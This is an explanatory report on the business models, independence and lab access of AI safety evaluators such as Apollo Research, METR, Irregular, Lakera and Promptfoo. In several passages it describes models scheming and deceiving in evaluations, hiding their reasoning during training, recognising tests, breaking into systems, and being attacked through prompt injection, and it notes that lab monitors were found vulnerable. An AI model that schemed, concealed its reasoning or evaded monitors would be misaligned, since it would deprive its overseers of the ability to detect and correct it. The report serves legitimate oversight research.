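Irregular doesn't seem to have lost any business over the incidents. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said that the company had lost no clients, that its work with the large labs had expanded over the past year, and that it now had 50 employees. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they would keep working with Irregular. A day later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company was raising money at more than three times its 2025 valuation, in a round that was led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital and was not yet final.

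Irregular sells to four rival labs at once, although Tom McGrath of Goodfire expected labs to demand exclusive use of an important technique or build it in-house. Labs probably accept this because a test of hacking ability doesn't give a lab's model an edge over its competitors, so they lose little by sharing the supplier. Anthropic also says that outside partners offer more varied test environments than it could build alone. But because the labs share a supplier, one configuration error reached all four.

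Irregular is also moving beyond testing. Nevo said that it now strengthens models' defensive abilities and helps train them to be safer. This resembles the drift that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned about, in which an evaluation company starts selling training environments. A lab could use a capture-the-flag exercise as easily to train a model to attack as to test it. Nothing public suggests that Irregular sells its exercises for that purpose, but outsiders have only the company's own description of its training work.

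Irregular shows less sign of moving towards ordinary businesses. In 2025 Sequoia Capital described enterprises as a market for later, because most companies had barely adopted AI. Irregular said in its funding announcement that year that its tools would serve deployers as well as developers, but the clients it listed in 2026 were still labs and government agencies.

Irregular has never published its revenue by customer, so outsiders can't tell how much losing one would hurt it. If its four named labs paid equal amounts, losing one would cost it a quarter of its lab revenue. It could probably survive that for some time, since the $80 million it raised in 2025 would cover four years of staff costs even at $400,000 a year for each of its 50 employees. Access to unreleased frontier models would be harder to replace than the revenue, because only a handful of companies have such models for it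 to test.

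## Apollo Research: evaluating labs while selling to their customers

Apollo Research tests frontier labs' models for signs of deception, and since early 2026 it has also offered monitoring software to companies that use those models. Irregular's known clients are labs and government agencies, while Apollo also wants to sell to deployers, which gives it a second source of income and some new conflicts of interest.

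### From charity project to company

Apollo began in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and legal matters for a young project. Its founders wanted to study models that appear to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. For the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it worked for. In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) said its goal was to help governments and AI developers understand and deal with such models.

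Labs soon began giving Apollo their models to test before release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 of these assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, including one that Apollo declined to complete. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. If Apollo earned the same fee for each assessment, about three-quarters of the income from them would have come from OpenAI.

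In 2025, Apollo recommended that Anthropic not deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, which engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The released version schemed half as often as the early one when Apollo gave it no goal or encouragement, but about as often when Apollo strongly urged it to pursue a goal. Apollo may have played no part in this improvement, since labs keep training models after sharing early versions.

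In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research wrote that it still didn't know whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It promised to make more targeted recommendations in future so that neither the developer nor the public would misunderstand them. Narrower advice may well be more accurate, but it is also easier for a customer to accept.

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet, and that it expected the safety of frontier systems to become a large market. The venture capital firm 50Y led the new company's seed round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several others. Apollo described the round as oversubscribed but did not give its size. Donations still pay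 for some of its research and policy work.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, also wanted investors to help fund computing power for automated safety research. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he predicted that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on it in 2026 or 2027. He thought donors should pay for some of this, but guessed that venture capital would arrive faster.

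### The order of customers

Apollo called its plan "frontier first". It would keep evaluating models for the labs while a separate team built the product. That team would build initially for companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and later adapt the product for a broader market.

This order sorts customers by how advanced their agents are, not by whether they train their own models. A software company that runs hundreds of coding agents probably runs into new kinds of failure well before a retailer with a chatbot. If a vendor learns anything from deployers that helps with more dangerous systems, it will probably learn it from customers like the software company.

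Hobbhahn also saw promise in evaluation software, interpretability tools and automated red-teaming, but he thought agent monitoring was the product most likely to both sell and transfer.

Coding agents were the natural place to start. *Apollo's product vision* (2026) says they were improving significantly while research agents showed only "early signs of life". Coding agents could work for hours with access to a company's files and the internet, and they sometimes did serious damage, such as deleting a customer's database. Labs also use them in their own research. A monitor that watches an agent at a software company therefore watches much the same kind of system that might one day sabotage a lab's safety work, although the agent inside the lab may be more capable and better at hiding.

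Apollo's longer-term plan is to move from single agents to teams of agents, and then to companies of agents. It expects new problems at each stage. In an agent company that accidentally rewards hiding failures, for example, the agents would learn to deceive one another and their owners. Few customers need protection from that today, so Apollo needs revenue from coding agents in the meantime.

### Watcher and its users

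*Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced Apollo's monitor, Watcher, in February with Tailscale, which sells software for secure private networks. Tailscale's gateway collects the records of a company's agents in one place, and Watcher searches them for more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and ignored instructions. Tailscale gave Apollo, a research organisation with no sales history, a way to reach businesses that already sent their agents' traffic through a single point. Apollo was still looking for development partners at the time.

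By May, Watcher could also block actions in real time. Apollo has since made it free to anyone who uses Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies that want to host it for a team can contact Apollo. Apollo Research's pitch in *Watcher is now self-serve* focuses mostly on exposed passwords and wrecked projects. Apollo therefore sought a broader market within a year of announcing that it would start at the frontier.

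Little is public about who uses Watcher. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* says the software monitors trillions of tokens (short chunks of text) a month for engineering teams at multinationals and at fast-growing companies that build agents, but it names none of these companies and gives no revenue. That volume could come from fewer people than it suggests. If a busy developer's agents process 50 million tokens a day, which is a guess, 2,000 such developers would account for two trillion in a month of 20 working days. That would be a good start for a new product, but use of free software doesn't show that people would pay for it.

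Apollo's work for labs helps it sell Watcher. Apollo Research's *FirewallMDM for coding agents*, a sales page for the product, presents Apollo's record of evaluation and policy work alongside the names of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the UK AI Security Institute and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. A head of security who can't judge a monitor's quality may reasonably trust a company that the labs trust. But if Apollo fell out with a lab, it would lose the lab's fees and some of its appeal to deployers.

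Apollo's home page also carries praise from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. If an accounting firm advertised with compliments from the directors of a company it audits, people would question its independence. The praise gives Apollo one more thing to lose by publishing a harsh report on OpenAI, though it doesn't show that Apollo has been lenient.

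Privacy makes it harder for Apollo to learn from these customers. When Apollo launched Watcher, it promised that companies could run the monitor on their own machines, so that sensitive records never left their control. This will appeal to a bank, but Apollo can't study failures in records it never sees. The free version connects to Apollo's cloud, so it may be more useful for research than some of the larger contracts.

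### Pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (July 2026) reported a pilot project in which Anthropic let Apollo look for weaknesses in auto mode, a Claude Code feature that decides whether the agent may take its next action. Apollo says Anthropic implemented the improvements it recommended. Apollo planned to repeat such projects, starting with frontier labs, whenever a lab released a new monitor or its models became riskier.

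This is better evidence of influence than is publicly available for most of Irregular's work, because Anthropic made a change in response to ordinary advice, not after an accident. But this evidence comes from Apollo, and auto mode is a feature for Anthropic's customers. The pilot doesn't show that Apollo can change how a lab trains a model or whether the lab releases it.

The project also created an unusual conflict of interest. Auto mode does much the same job as Watcher, so every improvement Apollo suggests to Anthropic gives Claude Code users less reason to install Apollo's product. Apollo also said it would use lessons from these projects in Watcher. An evaluator in this position might exaggerate the faults of a rival monitor or keep its best ideas for its own product. Nothing suggests that Apollo did either, and helping Anthropic probably protected far more people than Watcher could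 have reached in the same time. But a lab that lets Apollo study its monitor is teaching a competitor, and may want limits on what Apollo can reuse.

Apollo ran a second pilot in September, on the equivalent feature of OpenAI's Codex. In October, while still working with OpenAI on fixes, it announced that it would move away from testing labs' monitors from outside and concentrate on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work within a lab with access close to an employee's. It thought these would give a more complete picture of how a lab monitors its agents. Labs had promised in September to admit such evaluators, so Apollo could now ask for access that they hadn't offered when it planned the earlier projects.

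Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. They would examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether it appears in tests or in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

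EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It accepted them anyway, perhaps because limited access was better than none and a first project might lead to a better one.

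### The safeguards

Apollo published its rules on conflicts of interest in November 2025, two months before it became a company. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. This contradicts the ControlAI adviser Gabriel Alfour, who wrote that Apollo tests labs' models for free. However, the word "generally" allows exceptions.

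If an evaluator charges labs a market price, a lab can't quietly reward it with an inflated fee, and donors don't have to subsidise work that benefits a rich company. But charging full price also makes each customer more valuable, so an evaluator that replaces donations with fees has more to lose when a lab is unhappy.

Apollo also refuses work where payment depends on its findings, so a lab can't promise a bonus for a clean report or withhold the fee for a bad one. The lab can still decline to hire Apollo again, which no rule about a single contract can prevent. Apollo assessed seven OpenAI releases between August 2025 and July 2026. At a hypothetical price of $200,000 each, OpenAI would have owed $1.4 million whatever Apollo found, but another $1.4 million the next year would depend on OpenAI hiring Apollo again.

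Another rule forbids Apollo from taking grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from payment for the evaluations, so that labs don't become its owners or patrons. Anthropic, by contrast, owns shares in Goodfire. Apollo's rule covers money that comes directly from a lab, but as published it doesn't stop an investor in Apollo from also owning shares in one. Such an investor might lose more from a damaging report on the lab than it would gain from Apollo's reputation for honesty.

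Apollo's published rule bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in its evaluation. Recusal works well when one researcher owns shares in a lab and a colleague can take over. But it can't remove an interest that all the staff have, and everyone at Apollo benefits if OpenAI remains a customer. The rule also doesn't clearly cover a researcher who hopes to work at the lab one day.

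Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research or results, which gives its staff grounds to refuse a customer who wants a misleading summary. In February 2026, two weeks after the conversion, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo doesn't give a reason in its list of assessments, but a company determined to please Anthropic would have provided one.

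None of the published rules deals with the conflict between evaluating a lab's monitor and selling Watcher. Apollo wrote them before it had a product and described them as only some details of its internal policy, so it may have stricter rules. A simple added rule would bar Watcher's developers from projects that test a competing monitor, but then those projects would contribute less to Watcher.

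Apollo designed its board to resist pressure from investors. It reserved the third and sixth seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who already believes that frontier AI is dangerous. Mission directors hold one of the board's three seats now and will hold two of six when it expands, so the other directors could outvote them. Apollo did not mention a veto in its announcement, but said that more safeguards would follow.

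A mission director could object if investors wanted to abandon lab evaluations for a more profitable product. But if a researcher softens a sentence because OpenAI will read the draft, Kokotajlo is less likely to notice. There can be a safety reason for softening it as well as a financial one, since Apollo can't study unreleased models if the labs stop giving it access. A director who cares only about safety might find that reason more persuasive than an investor would.

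The terms of Apollo's pilot with OpenAI address this pressure more directly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

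These terms don't guarantee that readers will see the evidence, but they make it harder for OpenAI to hide that something is missing. Apollo has already used its freedom to complain about its most frequent customer, early in a four-month project. That counts against Alfour's claim that evaluators can't criticise a lab in public without losing access, at least when the criticism is about the access itself. A report that one of OpenAI's models had tried to undermine its controls would hurt OpenAI far more, and nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would invite Apollo back afterwards.

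### Which way Apollo has moved

So far, Apollo seems to have moved toward lab work instead of getting "pulled sideways", as Hobbhahn feared safety companies would. It listed six lab assessments in the six months after its conversion, including the one it declined, compared with ten in the 17 months before. In October it prioritized work inside labs over a testing service that it could have repeated for many customers and whose lessons it had planned to use in Watcher.

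Its research has also moved away from the market. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that Apollo's work on scheming now prioritizes understanding whether and how scheming will arise in future models over evaluating today's models. Deployers have little use for such research, and even a lab might prefer another test it can cite when it releases a model.

A few signs suggest a pull in the other direction. Watcher's advertising focuses on everyday accidents, which are what most buyers worry about. In January Apollo promised a separate product team, but by May product developers made up one half of a monitoring team and researchers the other. The two halves need to work closely for lessons from customers to improve the research, but the arrangement also makes it easier for a large customer's urgent request to take up a researcher's week.

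Apollo hasn't yet had to make the hardest choices. It took on investors only in January, donors still support some of its research, and it can afford to give away a version of Watcher. Apollo will be more tempted to favour easier customers if its seed money runs low while Watcher is growing faster than its work for labs.

Hobbhahn's argument for the product also depends on lessons from deployers reaching labs, and there is little evidence so far that they do. Apollo's plan to apply lessons from testing labs' monitors to Watcher would carry them in the opposite direction. Apollo publishes some of its monitoring research for labs to use, and says it tuned Watcher on tens of thousands of real records of coding agents at work. But it hasn't publicly identified a lab that changed its safeguards because of something Apollo learned from Watcher's customers.

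Watcher could still help by making Apollo less dependent on OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says that Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations. An evaluator that earned most of its money from hundreds of deployers would easily meet the financial requirement, and could afford to lose a lab's fees over an unfavourable report. That independence would have some value even if labs learned nothing technical from Watcher, but it requires Watcher to make money, and Apollo has published no figures showing that it does.

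## METR and the embedded evaluators: access without a sale

METR is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents. Several of the labs that work with Irregular and Apollo also give METR access to their unreleased models, and METR doesn't charge them. Its case is therefore the best evidence on whether an outsider has to be a paid supplier to get inside access to a frontier lab.

### What METR takes from labs

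METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from frontier lab employees.

Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, has said it took no payment from labs for running evaluations because it wants people to trust its verdicts when it judges the labs' own arguments that their models are safe. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how a lab trained a model, so METR has to compete with the labs to hire researchers who understand them. Doing this without payment from the labs is expensive, and METR relies on donors to fund it.

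Labs do give METR large numbers of free tokens for running their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a lab could raise METR's costs by withdrawing them. Donors could probably cover the cost of using public models, but only the lab can grant access to unreleased ones.

### From confidential pilots to public disagreement

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said that nobody should think its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an audit of either model. METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect a decision to deploy.

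By 2025 METR was publishing much more. Its published evaluation of GPT-5 left out some extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, listed these cuts publicly and said none had affected its conclusions. That October, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and further private evidence that METR obtained in writing and in conversation.

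Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then let METR test internal models and read their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR also wrote a private report for each lab. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, each lab could decide which of its private evidence METR published but had no editorial control. METR said the labs had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

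METR staff have also attacked the labs' defences. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one employee tested part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and METR announced both results. The monitors tested protect the labs from their own models, unlike the customer-facing monitors in Apollo's tests of Claude Code and Codex.

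In May 2026 METR said publicly that it did not think an Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research supported its own conclusion. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, although earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

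Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is stronger evidence against Alfour's claim that critics lose access than Apollo's complaint about OpenAI is. However, METR had only criticised an argument, and had not publicly said that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to release.

### What most outsiders see

Few evaluators get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) reports that as of December 2025, outsiders mostly worked through the public interface, in short testing windows and under confidential contracts. The paper is the founding framework of AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

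Some reviewers have had no time with a model before its release, others less than a week, and a few more than 20 business days. An evaluator with a month can design tests for the particular model, notice that some of them are broken, and run them again. An evaluator with four days mostly has to run tests it already has, with little time to check that they work.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and argue that credible audits need deep, secure access to private information. It also describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts stops a lab from training its next model on them, and Google DeepMind staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. However, hiding the prompts doesn't give the evaluator any information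 about how Google trained the model.

### Why the finished model may be too late

Apollo Research has made the fullest case for giving outsiders more access. In September 2026 it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It also listed evaluation awareness as a limit on such tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

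Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains how signs of scheming might disappear before the final test. A scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids visibly bad actions and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. Partway through training, one of those conditions may not yet hold, so the scheming could still be detected. Suppose a model's written reasoning starts to mention pleasing the grader to protect its own goals, and the developer responds by adding training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. This is sensible, but after enough such corrections the model may have learned only to hide those thoughts.

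An outsider could look for this by testing intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Apollo thinks labs should start immediately with the easiest arrangement, in which the evaluator sends its tests to the lab and the lab runs them. For a closer inspection, the evaluator would examine the training data and the records of the model's practice attempts to see whether the lab had rewarded the behaviour in real training. The evaluator could also read a log of the problems the developer saw and how the developer responded. Apollo thinks labs would find this log easier to share than the data.

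Secrecy is the main obstacle. Training data is valuable mostly in bulk, so an evaluator can study it on the lab's own machines while the lab limits how much leaves them. But a trick for training models better may fit in two sentences, and once an evaluator has learned it, the lab has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Labs also have some reason to worry about outsiders' security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

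Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it admits that nobody knows how to test for scheming properly, because nobody has yet watched a schemer emerge in real training. But its argument doesn't require much confidence in any particular theory of scheming. If there is a fair chance that evidence appears during training and later vanishes, someone should look while it is there, especially since Apollo expects that the work could run alongside training without delaying a release.

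Apollo is sceptical of pitching these assessments to labs as a way to catch expensive training errors early, because labs already have strong reasons to find those errors and know their own systems far better than an outsider could. Outsiders are most useful for problems that a lab has little commercial reason to investigate. Labs are therefore least likely to pay for the assessments that would improve safety the most, and donors, governments or legal requirements may have to create the demand.

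### The September commitments

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check that Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training as well as its finished models. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cites the accord as well.

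Anthropic announced in October that it had begun embedding outside evaluators, starting with METR. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

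The first results came on 5 November and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

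METR still disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see this disagreement but can't check most of the evidence that would help them decide who is right.

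In the spring project, by contrast, METR had seen less and the labs had held back little that mattered. It makes sense that evidence from deeper inside a lab would be harder to publish, though two projects on different subjects don't prove a rule. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that talk of "auditing" labs was premature, because the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, wanted labs and evaluators to publish the evidence so that others could develop standards from it. If nobody yet knows what a good assessment looks like, a trusted assessor's private judgement is worth less than it would be in accounting.

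OpenAI chose METR, Apollo, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

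Goodfire's role at OpenAI is harder to call independent evaluation. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it about whether the models are safe.

Anthropic also partnered with a much larger company, the consultancy Accenture. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the partnership as a way to create a full-service evaluation practice and cite it as an example of a lab commissioning and paying for an evaluation. Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it is unlikely to become financially dependent on a lab's fee. But it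 also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, and a harsh report could hurt that business. Startups that hoped to become the labs' paid evaluators now have a competitor that large companies already know.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, before signing any of these agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

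Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes working with METR could still send it something the company had not approved. The dismissals also don't show that OpenAI wanted to silence METR. Less than two weeks later, METR announced the weaknesses it had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI invited it back in November.

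The dispute matters for outsiders' independence anyway, because evaluators learn a lot from a lab's employees. An OpenAI employee can lose their job for answering an awkward question from METR, a risk METR's staff don't face when they ask it. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less, and METR may never learn what it missed. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees, but gives those employees no obvious protection. A written list of what employees may tell evaluators would help both sides and make a dispute like Korbak's easier to settle.

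### Capture without fees

Some critics think METR's refusal of fees solves only a small part of the problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close ties to the lab, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

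Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, because a bank, unlike a lab, can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR also has too few people for the role. It lists 27 technical staff, so placing six in each of four labs would leave three for everything else.

The social ties are harder to judge. METR needs people who understand how labs train models, and many of those people have friends at labs. Such ties might make a researcher slower to suspect a lab, or quicker to hear that something is wrong. METR's disagreements with Anthropic in May and November suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but we can't tell whether evaluators without such ties would have been harsher.

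Kalkar and colleagues think the lab controls the terms whether it invites evaluators or pays them. An invited evaluator may still face limits on what it can report, and a paid one has a conflict of interest as well. They worry that embedding will get everyone used to evaluation on the labs' terms. Several of them work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they would benefit from a wider system, but the agreements support their point about control. METR's rights at Anthropic are much like Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo generally charges labs and METR doesn't, but payment seems to have made little difference to what they may say.

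METR has therefore avoided financial capture and some of the pressure that comes with it. It still depends on labs for access and for permission to publish evidence, and its donors may be disappointed if a lab shuts it out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds a concern largely separate from funding, that embedding may achieve little if the findings don't influence a lab's decisions.

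### How outsiders get in

METR's history shows that payment isn't necessary for access. Reputation seems to matter more when a lab decides whom to invite. METR had worked with labs for more than three years before Anthropic gave it desks, and it had helped develop the idea behind many labs' safety policies, which is to plan stronger safeguards as models become more capable. A startup can't build that kind of record in its first year.

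Public pressure better explains the timing. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the September commitments to mounting public and political pressure, and the commitments followed a summer of break-ins by the labs' models. Pressure from those incidents can't explain everything, because four labs had joined METR's project in February, before they happened. The law had required little of this by the end of 2026. An Illinois law requiring outside audits of large developers doesn't take effect until 2028. Until then, a lab that regrets inviting an evaluator can usually let the agreement expire.

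A founder who wants to influence frontier labs therefore doesn't have to make them customers, but will have trouble copying METR. Donors will support a nonprofit that gives its evaluations away, but a startup's investors expect revenue. The startup could sell to deployers and ask labs only for access. It would still need a good enough reputation for labs to let it in, and enough revenue to compete with them for staff.

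## Lakera and Promptfoo: selling guardrails and testing to enterprises

Lakera and Promptfoo both started by selling to deployers. Lakera sold filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, while Promptfoo sold software that tests AI applications by attacking them. Both attracted large companies as customers, and they agreed to be acquired within six months of each other, Lakera by the security company Check Point and Promptfoo by OpenAI.

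### Lakera's filter

David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021. Its filters mainly guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads, such as a message, a document or a web page. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from the attacker's, so a chatbot with access to company files may follow the attacker's.

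The customer's application sends each exchange to Lakera's software, which checks for attacks, leaked data and forbidden content and returns a flag if it finds any. The application can then block the message, warn the user or just keep a record. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends checking the whole exchange after the model answers but before the user sees the answer. For agents, it recommends checking every step, including requests to use a tool, so the application can stop a suspicious action before it happens.

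Goldman (2024) reported in *Lakera snags $20 million* that Lakera's users included Dropbox, Citi and several Fortune 100 companies in technology and finance. The July 2024 funding round brought Lakera's total funding to $30 million. The venture arms of Dropbox and Citi took part, so Lakera's two best-known customers also had a financial interest in its success.

Dropbox's engineers tested the product before they bought it. McMillin, Wood and colleagues (2024) explain in *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* that they tried several filters with the models Dropbox already used and counted only what each filter added. If a filter blocked 90% of malicious prompts but the model already resisted 85%, they scored the filter at 5%. This sensibly avoids paying twice for the same protection, but it assumes that the filter catches every prompt the model resists. If the two made their mistakes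 independently, the filter would stop 90% of the 15% that got past the model, and together they would block 98.5%.

Dropbox also required a filter that ran on its own machines and sent no customer data to anyone else, so Lakera could learn from Dropbox's traffic only what Dropbox chose to share. Dropbox did pass on some of its research and examples of false alarms, but Lakera got many more attacks from Gandalf, its free online game in which players try to trick a model. By September 2025, Lakera had collected more than 80 million attack patterns. Purushotham (2025), in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, called this collection a "data moat" and a key reason Citi Ventures had invested. Lakera learned a large part of what it knew from people playing a game, whereas Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue that vendors learn which problems matter from deployers' real traffic.

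### Promptfoo's automated attacker

Ian Webster began Promptfoo as a side project while he was building AI products at the chat company Discord. Michael D'Angelo joined him later, and they founded the company in 2024. Insight Partners' *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025) describes how the software sends messages to the customer's application through its ordinary chat window or programming interface, as a user or an attacker would. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses that to design a harder test. The customer's developers then fix the flaw and can run the tests again whenever they change the application.

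The basic software is free and open source. Promptfoo earned money from large organisations that wanted a managed version, extra features or support. The number of users grew very quickly:

| Date | Developers | Fortune 500 companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 25,000 | not given |
| July 2025 | over 125,000 | 30 to 40 or more |
| December 2025 | over 200,000 | over 80 |
| March 2026 | over 350,000 | over 125 |

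All these figures come from Promptfoo or its investor Insight Partners, and they don't all measure the same thing. The July 2025 developer figure is a count of downloads, while the March 2026 figure is a count of people who had used the software, of whom 130,000 were active each month. Most users probably paid nothing. But the figures are good evidence that deployers wanted this kind of testing, especially since Promptfoo had grown to only 23 staff.

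Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* that labs also tested their models with Promptfoo before release, and its early users included engineers at Anthropic. But a lab could download the software like anyone else, so Promptfoo could serve labs without depending on them for access or revenue.

### How the two companies were sold

Check Point (2025) announced on 16 September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera. Check Point (2026) reported completing the purchase in the fourth quarter for about $190 million in net cash. The price was well below the estimate in Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*, but more than six times what Lakera had raised. Check Point now sells Lakera's products under its own name.

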